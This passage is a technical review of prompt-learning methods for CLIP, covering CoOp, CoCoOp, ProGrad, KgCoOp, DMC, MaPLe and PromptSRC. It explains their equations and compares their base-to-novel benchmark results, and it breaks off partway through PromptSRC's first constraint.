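# Prompt learning for CLIP after CoOp, and the base-to-novel benchmark

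## CoOp, CoCoOp and the base-to-novel test

Prompt learning adapts a large pretrained model to a task by training a few input vectors while the model's weights stay fixed. The technique comes from language model research, and Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) applied it to CLIP in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*. CLIP, an OpenAI model, places images and texts in one vector space, so it can classify an image by finding the nearest class description. The paper's method, CoOp (Context Optimization), replaces the hand-written words around a class name with trainable vectors and needs only a few labelled images per class.

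The same four researchers soon found a serious weakness in CoOp. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reported that a prompt learned from one set of classes did badly on other classes of the same dataset, usually worse than the hand-written prompt it had replaced. The paper proposed a remedy, CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization), and a test for the weakness. Later authors call this test base-to-novel generalization, and papers on new methods were still reporting scores on it in late 2026.

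### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector and a text encoder that turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) trained the two together on 400 million image-caption pairs. In each batch, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between each image and its own caption, and lowers it between each image and the other captions.

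To classify a picture, the user writes one sentence for each of the K candidate classes, for example "a photo of a {class}" with the class name filled in. The text encoder turns these sentences into K vectors, $w_1$ to $w_K$. If $x$ is the image's vector, the probability that CLIP assigns to class $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(x, w_y)/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(\cos(x, w_i)/\tau)}$$

This is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to one. The temperature $\tau$, which CLIP learned in pretraining, controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so without the temperature the probabilities would be nearly flat. Radford and colleagues capped the scaling of the scores at a factor of 100, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.01. At that setting, an image with a cosine similarity of 0.30 to "cat" and 0.25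 to "dog" gets scores of 30 and 25, which makes "cat" about 148 times as probable as "dog".

An ordinary image classifier stores one trained weight vector per class, so it cannot recognize a class that was missing from its training data. CLIP produces its weight vectors from text, so it can add a class given only the name, but CoOp turned out to damage this ability.

The wording of the sentence can greatly affect accuracy. According to the CoOp paper, adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than 5 percentage points on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects. Users therefore write a separate template for each dataset: "a photo of a {class}, a type of pet" for cat and dog breeds, "{class} texture." for textures, and "a centered satellite photo of {class}." for land seen from above. Finding a good template takes trial and error, and the result may not be the best one possible.

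### CoOp: training the words around the class name

CoOp hands this search to gradient descent. Before a text enters CLIP's text encoder, each of its tokens (words or pieces of words) becomes a vector of 512 numbers. CoOp keeps the vectors of the class name and puts M free vectors in front of them, where "a photo of a" would have stood:

$$t_i = [v_1][v_2] \ldots [v_M][\text{class}_i]$$

These are the context vectors, and all classes share them. During training, the text encoder turns the K prompts into K class vectors, and the softmax above compares these with the vector of a labelled training image. The loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which is large when CLIP gives the correct class $y$ a low probability. The gradient of this loss passes back through the text encoder, but training updates only the context vectors. With four context vectors, CoOp trains 4 × 512 = 2,048 parameters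 in a model of about 150 million.

Training more of CLIP can reduce its accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the whole image encoder on 16 images per ImageNet class, accuracy fell to 18.28%, compared with 58.18% for CLIP with a hand-written prompt and 62.95% for CoOp. Across their 11 datasets, with 16 shots, a ResNet-50 image encoder and 16 context vectors, CoOp beat the hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average. The gain was over 45 points on satellite images but much smaller on pets and food, where extra training images stopped helping. Zhou and colleagues thought this looked like overfitting.

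The learned vectors are hard to interpret. The CoOp paper lists the closest entry in CLIP's vocabulary for each one. The entries for the pet prompt included "fluffy" and "paw", but the full sequence of words made no sense.

All of these experiments used the same classes for training and testing. Even the paper's robustness checks, which replaced ImageNet photographs with sketches and other unusual renditions, used ImageNet's class names. It was still unknown whether a learned prompt would work with a class name not used in training.

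### The test, step by step

The 2022 paper answered it with the following procedure.

1. Take the 11 image datasets of the CoOp paper. Two cover general objects (ImageNet and Caltech101) and five cover fine distinctions within one kind of thing (pets, cars, flowers, food and aircraft). The others cover scenes (SUN397), human actions (UCF101), textures (DTD) and satellite images (EuroSAT).
2. Split the classes of each dataset into two halves. One half supplies the base classes and the other the novel classes, which the paper calls "new".
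3. Draw 16 training images at random for each base class.
4. Train the prompt on these images alone. The backbone is CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder, a vision transformer and the best that the authors had available. CoOp and CoCoOp both use four context vectors, which start out as the word vectors of "a photo of a".
5. Classify the test images of the base classes, with only the base class names as candidates. This gives the base accuracy.
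6. Put the novel class names behind the same learned context and classify the test images of the novel classes, with only the novel names as candidates. This gives the novel accuracy.
7. Average over three runs, and then over the 11 datasets.

A later project's version of the dataset code, hosted on Hugging Face, splits the classes by sorting their numeric labels and taking the first half as base, rounding up. It then renumbers the classes within each half. The 37 pet breeds become 19 base and 18 novel classes. EuroSAT has 10 classes, so a prompt trains on 16 images from each of 5 base classes, or 80 in total, and a test image from the novel half has five possible answers.

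The test gives each half its own list of candidates, so a model cannot mistake a novel class for a base class. *OpenworldAUC* (2025) criticises the test for leaving out this kind of error, which the CoCoOp paper partly covered with an extra test on all classes together. CoOp's class-specific variant cannot be used in the base-to-novel test because it trains separate context vectors for every class and has none for a class without training images.

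### What the harmonic mean does to CoOp's score

The 2022 paper sums up the two accuracies in their harmonic mean, a score already in use in research on zero-shot learning:

$$\text{HM} = \frac{2 \times \text{base} \times \text{novel}}{\text{base} + \text{novel}}$$

The averages over the 11 datasets, in percent, were these:

| Method | Base | Novel | HM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, hand-written prompts | 69.34 | 74.22 | 71.70 |
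| CoOp | 82.69 | 63.22 | 71.66 |
| CoCoOp | 80.47 | 71.69 | 75.83 |

CoOp's accuracy is 82.69% on the base classes and 63.22% on the novel ones. The harmonic mean is 2 × 82.69 × 63.22 / (82.69 + 63.22) = 71.66%, slightly below the 71.70% of zero-shot CLIP. Compared with CLIP, CoOp gained 13.35 points on the base classes and lost 11.00 on the novel ones, and these changes nearly cancel in the harmonic mean.

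The plain mean would have put CoOp ahead, at 72.96 to CLIP's 71.78. If $m$ is the plain mean and $d$ is half the gap between base and novel accuracy, the harmonic mean equals $m - d^2/m$, so the deduction grows with the square of the gap. It is 0.08 points for CLIP and 1.30 for CoOp, just enough to erase CoOp's lead.

The HM in the average row is the harmonic mean of the two averaged accuracies, and recent papers such as *ProCAP* (2026) compute it the same way. Averaging the harmonic means of the 11 datasets would instead give 71.59 for CLIP, 70.83 for CoOp and 75.44 for CoCoOp. CLIP would still rank above CoOp, but the gap, which is close to zero in the average row, would widen to 0.76 points.

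The two halves are also not equally hard. CLIP, without training on either, scores almost 5 points higher on the novel half. The 2022 paper stresses the gap of nearly 20 points between CoOp's base and novel accuracy, but that gap combines the effect of training with the difference in difficulty. Comparing CoOp with CLIP on the same half avoids this problem. CoOp's novel accuracy was lower than CLIP's on all 11 datasets, by 0.26 points on ImageNet and by as much as 21.45 on human actions. On textures, training raised base accuracy from 53.24% to 79.44% but lowered novel accuracy from 59.90% to 41.18%.

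This is not too surprising, because the cross-entropy loss contains only base classes. The context vectors are therefore free to move in any direction that separates those classes, whatever this does to the vectors of other class names. The effect also occurs in models other than the original CLIP, though its size depends heavily on the model. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, ran CoOp on two newer image-text models. On PE-Core, it reached 89.2% on base classes, but novel accuracy dropped to 81.3%, from 85.8% with hand-written prompts. On SigLIP, novel accuracy dropped only about one point, from 80.7% to 79.7%.

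### CoCoOp: a prompt that depends on the image

Zhou and colleagues blamed the failure on CoOp's static context. After training, CoOp uses the same context vectors for every image, and those vectors are optimized for the training classes. CoCoOp varies the context with the image.

The addition is a small network called the Meta-Net. It takes the image's vector $x$ from CLIP's image encoder and computes from it a single vector $\pi$ with the dimension of a word vector. CoCoOp then adds $\pi$ to every context vector:

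$$v_m(x) = v_m + \pi, \quad m = 1, \ldots, M$$

Everything else stays as in CoOp. The shifted context vectors go in front of each class name, the frozen text encoder turns the prompts into class vectors, and a softmax over their similarities to the image vector gives the class probabilities. Training updates the context vectors and the Meta-Net together, using only labels from the base classes.

The Meta-Net has two linear layers with a simple nonlinearity between them, and its hidden layer is 16 times narrower than its input. All M context vectors share its single output. This keeps the method small, at about 35,000 trainable parameters, whereas the more obvious design would use a separate network for each vector.

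"Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models" argues that computing the context from the image should reduce overfitting because the context then has to describe that image, which shifts the focus of training from a fixed set of classes to each input, and so to the task as a whole. The paper compares this to image captioning. A caption-like context for a photograph of a wind farm could be useful even if "wind farm" was never among the training classes. This is a plausible intuition, but nothing in the mathematics forces the Meta-Net to describe the image. It learns from the same base-class labels and the same loss as CoOp's vectors, and could instead learn another shortcut for telling the base classes apart, so the case for CoCoOp rests on its results.

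CoCoOp's average accuracy was 8.47 points higher than CoOp's on novel classes and 2.22 points lower on base classes. Five of the 11 datasets gained more than 10 points on their novel classes. Cars had the largest drop in base accuracy, 7.63 points, but gained 13.19 points on novel classes. Aircraft was the only dataset where CoCoOp's harmonic mean (27.74) was below CoOp's (28.75), and that mean was also below CLIP's (31.09).

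### Where the improvement comes from

CoCoOp has about 17 times as many trainable parameters as CoOp, so the extra capacity might explain the gain. The CoCoOp paper tests this on ImageNet with an enlarged CoOp, which has no Meta-Net but uses 60 context vectors instead of four, making it similar in size to CoCoOp. The enlarged CoOp scored 76.16% on base classes and 65.34% on novel classes, for an HM of 70.34. CoCoOp scored 75.98% and 70.43%, for an HM of 73.10. Ordinary CoOp had an HM of 71.92, so the extra vectors lowered its score. This is evidence against the idea that size alone helps, though it is thin because it comes from one dataset.

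The control did not equalize training length. CoOp usually trains for up to 200 epochs (passes through the training images), while CoCoOp trained for 10. Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues (2022) also ran plain CoOp for 10 epochs in *MaPLe*, the paper that introduced a later method of that name. It scored 80.85% on base classes and 70.02% on novel ones, for an HM of 75.04. Shorter training thus recovered 6.80 of the 8.47 points that CoCoOp had gained on novel classes, without a Meta-Net. The settings did not match exactly, because this run used batches of four images and CoCoOp had used one. Even so, it is difficult to credit the image-dependent prompt with much more than the remaining 1.67 points.

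Two other papers support this. *Understanding and Mitigating Overfitting in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) tracked CoOp's test accuracy over 50 epochs of training. Accuracy on base classes rose until about the tenth epoch and then declined, while accuracy on novel classes kept declining as training went on. *Overcoming the Pitfalls of Vision-Language Model Finetuning for OOD Generalization* (2024) also links the gap between CoOp's base and novel scores to its long training schedule. CoOp's weakness on novel classes is real, but a good part of its measured size comes from how long CoOp was trained. Later comparisons still use CoOp's score of 71.66, which comes from a prompt trained for too long.

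### What CoCoOp left unsolved

One of the two limits the CoCoOp paper acknowledges is the method's heavy use of computation and memory. In CoOp all images share the same prompts, so the text encoder processes each class once per batch. CoCoOp needs a fresh set of prompts for every image. On the base half of ImageNet, which has 500 classes, a batch of 32 images would require 16,000 prompts, compared with 500 for CoOp. This takes so much memory that CoCoOp was trained with a batch size of 1. CoCoOp is also slower than CoOp after training. At a batch size of 100, Khattak and colleagues measured 15.1 images per second for CoCoOp and 1,353 for CoOp.

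CoCoOp's other limit is its accuracy on novel classes, which was still lower than that of CLIP with hand-written prompts on 7 of the 11 datasets, although those prompts had been tuned earlier with all the classes in view. The gap was widest on aircraft, where CoCoOp reached 23.71% and CLIP 36.29%, and it averaged 2.53 points over all the datasets. Later methods tried to close this gap, preferably without computing new prompts for every image.

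## ProGrad and KgCoOp: keeping the learned prompt close to the hand-written one

ProGrad and KgCoOp return to CoOp's fixed context vectors and change only the training. Both are based on the premise that CLIP with a hand-written prompt already has the knowledge needed for novel classes, and that CoOp's training destroys some of it. Both therefore use zero-shot CLIP as a reference during training. ProGrad compares the predictions of the learned and hand-written prompts on the training images, while KgCoOp compares the class vectors that the two prompts produce.

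### ProGrad: removing the conflicting part of a training step

Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning*, began by showing that CoOp can fail even on the classes it was trained on. With only one training image per class of car or pet, CoOp's accuracy fell as training went on and ended well below that of zero-shot CLIP. Heat maps of the image regions behind the predictions suggested that CoOp's prompt relied more on the background of car photographs, while the hand-written prompt relied on the car.

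ProGrad (prompt-aligned gradient) checks every training step against CLIP's predictions. To do this, it computes two gradients with respect to the context vectors. A gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and training moves the opposite way. $G_d$ is the gradient of CoOp's cross-entropy loss. $G_g$ is the gradient of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the learned prompt's probabilities $p$ are from the zero-shot probabilities $p_{zs}$:

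$$L_{kl} = \sum_i p_{zs}(i \mid x) \log \frac{p_{zs}(i \mid x)}{p(i \mid x)}$$

If the two gradients do not conflict, meaning that the angle between them is at most 90 degrees, ProGrad uses $G_d$ unchanged. Otherwise it removes the component of $G_d$ that lies along $G_g$:

$$G = \begin{cases} G_d & \text{if } G_d \cdot G_g \ge 0 \\ G_d - \lambda \, \dfrac{G_d \cdot G_g}{\lVert G_g \rVert^2} \, G_g & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

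Suppose the prompt had only two trainable numbers, with $G_d = (1, -1)$ and $G_g = (0, 1)$. Their dot product is −1, so the two gradients conflict. An ordinary CoOp step would lower the first number and raise the second, and raising the second increases the KL divergence. With $\lambda = 1$, ProGrad uses $(1, -1) + (0, 1) = (1, 0)$ instead, which changes only the first number. For a small step, the cross-entropy still falls, though half as fast, and the KL divergence stays the same.

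Setting $\lambda = 0$ reduces ProGrad to CoOp. Zhu and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ by default and 0.8 with 16 images per class. The rule only blocks harmful steps and never pulls the prompt back towards CLIP. If the learned prompt starts identical to the hand-written one, the KL divergence is at its minimum and $G_g$ is zero, so the first step is an ordinary CoOp step.

The paper also derives an upper bound on ProGrad's generalization error that is at most half the bound for CoOp. This is weak support for the method, because a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error. The derivation also assumes that the task's images differ little from CLIP's pretraining data, which is doubtful for satellite images and textures.

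### How much ProGrad gained

Zhu and colleagues ran the base-to-novel test with a ResNet-50 image encoder and four images per class, a smaller setting than CoCoOp's. ProGrad had an HM of 69.06, compared with 65.58 for CoOp. It was more accurate than CoOp on both the novel classes (65.96% against 61.26%) and the base classes (73.29% against 71.96%). Zero-shot CLIP scored 65.91% on the novel classes, so ProGrad kept CLIP's accuracy there but barely improved on it.

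A simpler use of the KL divergence would be to add it to the loss with a fixed weight, which researchers call knowledge distillation. Zhu and colleagues tried five weights. The table gives the average accuracy over 11 datasets, in percent, with the best distillation weight for each number of training images:

| Images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 59.46 | 62.37 | 66.79 | 70.04 | 73.49 |
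| CoOp with distillation | 61.52 | 64.07 | 67.74 | 70.90 | 73.39 |
| ProGrad | 62.61 | 64.90 | 68.45 | 71.41 | 74.28 |

ProGrad beat the best distillation weight in every column, by 0.51 to 1.09 points. With 16 images, distillation did worse than plain CoOp at all five weights. This may be because a fixed loss term keeps pulling towards CLIP's predictions even when there are enough labels to correct them. The test classes were the same as the training classes, so the experiment does not show whether ProGrad also beats distillation on novel classes.

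Using CLIP as the reference also passes its mistakes on to the learned prompt. Zhu and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP had also misclassified a large proportion of the images that CoOp classified correctly and ProGrad did not. When they computed $G_g$ from a prompt trained on the full dataset instead of the hand-written one, ProGrad's average accuracy with one image per class rose from 62.61% to 74.14%. Such a prompt is not available in a real few-shot task, but the experiment shows how much ProGrad's accuracy depends on the reference. *Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* (2026) tries to improve the reference by replacing the single template with several descriptive phrases per class.

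### KgCoOp: a penalty on the class vectors

*Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization* (Yao, Zhang and Xu, 2023) measured how far CoOp's class vectors had moved from those of the hand-written prompt. Across the 11 datasets, a larger distance went with a larger relative drop in novel accuracy. Textures had the largest distance and the largest drop, from 59.90% to 47.54%, a relative drop of 20.63%. This alone does not show that the distance causes the drop, since longer training could increase both.

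Their method, KgCoOp (Knowledge-guided Context Optimization), reduces the distance directly by adding a penalty to CoOp's loss:

$$L = L_{ce} + \lambda L_{kg}, \qquad L_{kg} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert w_i - w_i^{clip} \rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of base classes, $w_i$ is the vector that the learned prompt gives for class $i$, and $w_i^{clip}$ is the vector from the hand-written prompt. Yao and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 8; it is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in ProGrad. For vectors of length one, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so later papers often call this a cosine penalty.

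KgCoOp's penalty uses only base classes, but it can also help novel classes because all classes share the same context vectors. A context that produces nearly the same text embeddings as "a photo of a" for dozens of base names will probably produce similar ones for other names. This isn't guaranteed, because the text encoder is nonlinear and the context could match the hand-written prompt only on the base names. This risk seems greater on EuroSAT, which has five base classes, than on ImageNet, which has 500.

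KgCoOp's choice to measure the distance after the text encoder may also matter. Zhu and colleagues had penalized the distance before the encoder, between the learned context vectors and the original word vectors. With 16 images per class, this reached 72.92% accuracy, while plain CoOp reached 73.48% in the same comparison. The evidence is limited because they tried only one penalty weight and tested on the training classes. Still, closeness at the encoder's input does not ensure closeness at its output, which determines the classification.

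### KgCoOp's results and ablations

With 16 images per class and the ViT-B/16 image encoder, Yao and colleagues reported these averages:

| Method | Base | Novel | HM | Training time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, hand-written prompts | 69.34 | 74.22 | 71.70 | none |
| CoOp | 82.63 | 67.99 | 74.60 | 6 ms |
| CoCoOp | 80.47 | 71.69 | 75.83 | 160 ms |
| ProGrad | 82.48 | 70.75 | 76.16 | 22 ms |
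| KgCoOp | 80.73 | 73.6 | 77.0 | 6 ms |

CoOp's HM is almost 3 points higher here than in the CoCoOp paper. Compared with this stronger baseline, KgCoOp scored 5.61 points higher on novel classes and 1.90 points lower on base classes. KgCoOp took no longer to train than CoOp because the hand-written prompt's class vectors never change, so it computes them only once. CoCoOp's training time of 160 ms is partly due to its batch size of 1, compared with 32 for the other methods.

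KgCoOp's novel accuracy was higher than CLIP's on 7 of the 11 datasets. It was lower on flowers, aircraft, textures and human actions, which brought its average down to 0.6 points below CLIP's. The largest remaining gap was on textures, the dataset that had best illustrated the link between distance and lost accuracy. KgCoOp reached 54.99% on the novel classes there, compared with 59.90% for CLIP and 56.00% for CoCoOp.

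Varying the weight of the penalty gave the following results:

| $\lambda$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{kg}$ | 0.18 | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| HM | 75.38 | 76.18 | 76.31 | 76.86 | 76.82 | 77.0 | 76.79 |

This is better evidence than the pattern across datasets, because here Yao and colleagues changed the distance themselves. A weight of 1 gave half of the improvement, and results hardly changed between 4 and 10, so the method does not need careful tuning. With a weight of 0, KgCoOp's loss is the same as CoOp's, yet the HM is 75.38, higher than the 74.60 reported for CoOp. The penalty therefore added 1.6 points within the sweep, rather than the 2.4 points implied by the reported CoOp result.

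The distances in the table come from ImageNet, where a weight of 8 made $L_{kg}$ 30 times smaller. KgCoOp still kept most of CoOp's gain over CLIP on ImageNet's base classes, with 75.83% accuracy, versus 76.46% for CoOp and 72.43% for CLIP. Small movements can be enough because CLIP's low temperature magnifies differences in cosine similarity.

Yao and colleagues also added the penalty to CoCoOp and ProGrad. CoCoOp's novel accuracy rose from 71.69% to 74.75% and ProGrad's from 70.75% to 74.72%, which put both slightly above zero-shot CLIP. Their base accuracy fell by 2.5 and 3.8 points, so their HM rose by only about half a point, to 76.32 and 76.63. KgCoOp by itself still had the highest HM.

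### Which method preserves more

Yao and colleagues criticize ProGrad for discarding much of what can be learned from the training images whenever it conflicts with CLIP's predictions. They argue that KgCoOp discards nothing and only keeps the learned prompt close to the hand-written one. This is hard to accept because, in their own results, KgCoOp's base accuracy is 1.75 points lower than ProGrad's, and they acknowledge in their conclusion that the method may weaken performance on the training classes. A strong penalty can also stop a prompt from learning something useful, even though it never deletes part of a gradient.

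*Generalizable Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) argues that KgCoOp's distance penalty leaves too little room to adapt to the base classes, while ProGrad's KL divergence is too soft a constraint to carry over all of CLIP's general knowledge. This fits the averages above, where ProGrad is stronger on base classes and KgCoOp on novel ones.

The two papers report opposite rankings of ProGrad and CoCoOp on novel classes. In the ProGrad paper, ProGrad's novel accuracy is 65.96% and CoCoOp's is 60.77%. In the KgCoOp paper's 16-shot comparison, ProGrad's is 70.75% and CoCoOp's is 71.69%. The different image encoder and number of training images do not explain the reversal, because the KgCoOp paper also tests ProGrad's original setting, ResNet-50 with four images per class, and reports 64.95% for ProGrad and 65.74% for CoCoOp. Most of the change is in CoCoOp's score, which is about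 5 points higher than in the ProGrad paper, while ProGrad's is about 1 point lower.

The ProGrad paper may therefore have used an unusually weak run of CoCoOp. It lists 100 epochs of training for most datasets at four images per class and mentions no exception for CoCoOp, which was trained for 10 epochs in its own paper. The longer training is a plausible cause, since it had already hurt CoOp on novel classes. Both papers show ProGrad ahead of CoOp on novel classes, but only the ProGrad paper shows it ahead of CoCoOp.

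Neither method fully preserves CLIP's ability to work on other datasets. *CoCoA-Mix* (2025) found that both improved accuracy on the dataset used for training but did not beat zero-shot CLIP on a different one. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a ProGrad prompt trained on ImageNet averaged 57.36% over the 11 datasets, including ImageNet, compared with 55.70% for CoOp. Zero-shot CLIP averaged 58.77%, though it had the advantage of a template for each dataset.

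### Two prompts instead of one

Marouf, Oublal and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, argue that methods like KgCoOp are limited because one prompt has to serve two aims. Once training on KgCoOp's loss has converged, the total gradient is zero:

$$\nabla L_{ce} = -\lambda \nabla L_{kg}$$

The two gradients now point in opposite directions, so no small change to the prompt can reduce both losses. Changing $\lambda$ or using a different penalty only gives a different trade-off between them.

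The mathematics is right, but as Marouf and colleagues acknowledge, it applies to any weighted sum of two losses and does not prove that two prompts would do better. Their case depends on experiments, which build on an earlier single-prompt method, *MERGETUNE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). *MERGETUNE* takes a finished CoOp or KgCoOp prompt and trains it further with a penalty like KgCoOp's and an extra loss term that keeps the classification loss low along a straight line between the old and new class vectors. Marouf and colleagues tried seven changes to this method on two datasets, all still with a single prompt. The largest gain was 0.40 HM points, little more than they got by retuning the weight of the existing penalty.

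Decoupled Mode Connectivity (DMC) trains two copies of the finished prompt:

1. The specialized prompt learns from the cross-entropy loss on base classes. A KL term, similar to the divergence in ProGrad, keeps its predictions near CLIP's.
2. The general prompt learns from a penalty like KgCoOp's, which keeps its class vectors near the hand-written prompt's.
3. At each step, DMC also mixes the two sets of class vectors in a random proportion and trains both prompts so that the mixture classifies base images well.
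4. At test time, DMC uses a fixed mixture of 80% general and 20% specialized vectors, rescaled to length one. It computes this mixture once, so classifying an image costs the same as with one prompt.

The separation is incomplete because the third step also sends cross-entropy gradients to the general prompt. Marouf and colleagues chose the 20% share using Flowers102 and Caltech101, which also count towards the reported averages. They note that accuracy on base classes alone cannot identify the best share.

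Starting from CoOp, DMC reached an average HM of 77.23, compared with 76.45 for the DMC paper's own run of MergeTune. Starting from KgCoOp, it reached 76.76, compared with 76.43. The comparison slightly favours DMC, because it used the checkpoint that performed best on base-class validation data, while MergeTune used its final one. Some gains are also uncertain. The largest, 2.30 points on EuroSAT when starting from CoOp, is smaller than the variation between training runs on that dataset. The gain of 1.83 points on cars is much clearer.

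DMC's advantage is less clear against published scores. DMC's reported averages are means of the 11 datasets' harmonic means. KgCoOp's published results average 76.71 when computed that way, so DMC's improvement on KgCoOp is only 0.05 points. Wang and colleagues had reported 77.24 for MergeTune on CoOp and 77.98 on KgCoOp, but they computed the harmonic mean from the average accuracies, which raises KgCoOp's score by 0.3 points. That difference is probably too small to put DMC ahead of MergeTune's published result on KgCoOp.

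The penalty towards the hand-written prompt matters more than the second prompt. In an ablation by Marouf and colleagues on four datasets, MergeTune with one prompt had an average HM of 81.48, and DMC without its KL term had 81.84. Removing the penalty as well lowered DMC's score to 78.07.

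## MaPLe and PromptSRC: prompts in both encoders

CoOp, CoCoOp, ProGrad and KgCoOp all place their trainable vectors in the text encoder and leave the image encoder unchanged, so training never changes an image's vector. MaPLe (Multi-modal Prompt Learning) adds trainable vectors to the image encoder too. This raised accuracy, but it also makes overfitting easier. A later method, PromptSRC (Prompting with Self-regulating Constraints), adds three constraints to prevent overfitting.

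### The case for changing the image side

CLIP's predictions depend on both of its encoders, and the *MaPLe* paper argues that adapting only one is incomplete. Suppose the image encoder gives photographs of two aircraft models nearly the same vectors. A text prompt can move only the class vectors, but trainable vectors in the image encoder can move the photographs' vectors apart.

The paper supports this with plots of image vectors from three datasets, in which the classes form clearer groups with MaPLe than with CoCoOp. CoCoOp leaves CLIP's image vectors unchanged, so the plots show an effect of training the image side. They are only suggestive, though, because correct classification also requires the image vectors to lie near the vectors for the right class names.

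### How MaPLe works

In the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, each encoder is a transformer with 12 layers. A layer receives a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and updates each one using the others. The tokens represent words in the text encoder and patches of the picture in the image encoder, which also has a class token whose final state becomes the image vector.

CoOp adds trainable tokens only at the input of the text encoder. MaPLe uses deep prompts, which means that it adds new trainable tokens at each of the first $J$ layers. If $W$ stands for the word tokens and $P$ for the prompt tokens, layer $i$ of the text encoder computes

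$$[\_, W_i] = \mathcal{L}_i([P_{i-1}, W_{i-1}]), \quad i = 1, \ldots, J$$

The underscore marks the outputs at the prompt positions. MaPLe discards these and inserts the next layer's trainable tokens in their place. After layer $J$ it inserts no new tokens, and the remaining layers process the last prompt tokens along with the word tokens.

The image encoder has no free prompt tokens of its own. MaPLe computes them from the text tokens with a linear map $\mathcal{F}$, the coupling function, and each layer has a separate one:

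$$\tilde{P}_{i-1} = \mathcal{F}_{i-1}(P_{i-1})$$

Layer $i$ of the image encoder processes the tokens $\tilde{P}_{i-1}$ together with the class token and the patch tokens. As on the text side, MaPLe replaces the outputs at the prompt positions with new tokens until layer $J$. The map is necessary because text tokens have 512 dimensions and image tokens have 768. During training, gradients from the image encoder pass back through the map and also update the text tokens.

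MaPLe sets $J$ to 9 and uses two tokens per layer in each encoder. At the first text layer, the two tokens start as the word vectors of "a photo", while "of a" stays fixed. All the other tokens start with random values. Training takes five epochs, half as many as CoCoOp.

The text tokens account for only 9 × 2 × 512 = 9,216 trainable parameters. The nine coupling functions, each with 512 × 768 weights and 768 offsets, bring the total to 3.55 million, or 2.85% of CLIP's size. MaPLe is as fast as CoOp after training because none of its tokens depend on the image.

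### What the coupling adds

The *MaPLe* paper compares several ways of placing the tokens. These are averages over the 11 datasets, in percent:

| Trainable tokens | Base | Novel | HM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both encoders, coupled, first layer only | 80.10 | 73.52 | 76.67 |
| Image encoder only, deep | 80.24 | 73.43 | 76.68 |
| Text encoder only, deep | 81.72 | 73.81 | 77.56 |
| Both encoders, deep, uncoupled | 82.15 | 74.07 | 77.90 |
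| MaPLe: both encoders, deep, coupled | 82.28 | 75.14 | 78.55 |

Prompting at several layers instead of one made the largest difference, raising the harmonic mean (HM) of the coupled design by 1.88 points. Adding uncoupled image prompts to deep text prompts raised HM by only 0.34 points. Coupling the two added another 0.65, nearly all of it from novel classes.

According to the paper, coupling helps because the two sets of prompts interact during training, but the evidence is mixed. The uncoupled version also differed from MaPLe in depth and size, with tokens in all 12 layers instead of nine and only 31,488 parameters. Size alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since a CoCoOp enlarged to about MaPLe's size scored only 75.86. But sharing one coupling function across all layers, which cut the parameters to 0.41 million, gave an HM of 78.11, only 0.21 above the uncoupled version. Reversing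 the direction, so that image tokens determined text tokens, gave 77.10, which is worse than no coupling. The paper attributes this to information lost in going from 768 numbers to 512, but the result still shows that interaction between the encoders is not enough by itself.

The coupling also does not limit which image tokens MaPLe can learn, because a free linear map can send two linearly independent text tokens to any two image tokens. Any effect of the coupling must therefore come from how it changes the course of training rather than from ruling out bad solutions.

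On the full benchmark, MaPLe improved on CoCoOp by 1.81 points on base classes, 3.45 on novel classes and 2.72 in HM. Its novel accuracy of 75.14% is 0.92 points above that of CLIP with hand-written prompts, and almost all of this lead comes from EuroSAT. MaPLe beat CLIP on the novel classes of seven datasets but trailed it by more than five points on flowers.

### How overfitting comes back

MaPLe trains on the same loss as CoOp, computed only over the base classes. Tokens in both encoders can lower this loss in more ways than tokens in one, because they can change the class vectors, the image vectors, or both. The loss does not penalize changes that worsen the match between images and names from other classes.

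*Self-regulating Prompts* (Khattak, Wasim and colleagues, 2023), which introduced PromptSRC, shows how large this effect can be. Its baseline has independent prompts in both encoders, with four tokens in each of the first nine layers. It reached 84.21% on base classes but only 71.79% on novel ones, for an HM of 77.51. The uncoupled prompts in the *MaPLe* paper had scored 82.15% and 74.07%, so the newer baseline gained about two points on base classes and lost slightly more on novel ones.

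Both more tokens and longer training may have contributed. The *MaPLe* paper found that longer prompts left base accuracy about the same but lowered novel accuracy. Khattak and colleagues found that novel accuracy also fell as they trained the baseline for longer. PromptSRC trains for 20 epochs, four times as long as MaPLe. Parameter count is a poor guide here, because the baseline has about 46,000 parameters and MaPLe has 77 times as many.

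Stopping earlier would protect novel classes at the cost of base accuracy. PromptSRC instead keeps the long schedule and constrains what the prompts learn.

### First constraint: agreement with frozen CLIP

For every training image, PromptSRC runs CLIP both with and without the trainable tokens. Let $x_p$ and $w_p$ be the image and class vectors with prompts, and $x_0$ and $w_0$ those of frozen CLIP. The added loss has three parts:

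$$L_{SCL} = 10 \, \lVert x_p - x_0 \rVert_1 + 25 \, \lVert w_p - w_0 \rVert_1 + D_{KL}(p_p, p_0)$$

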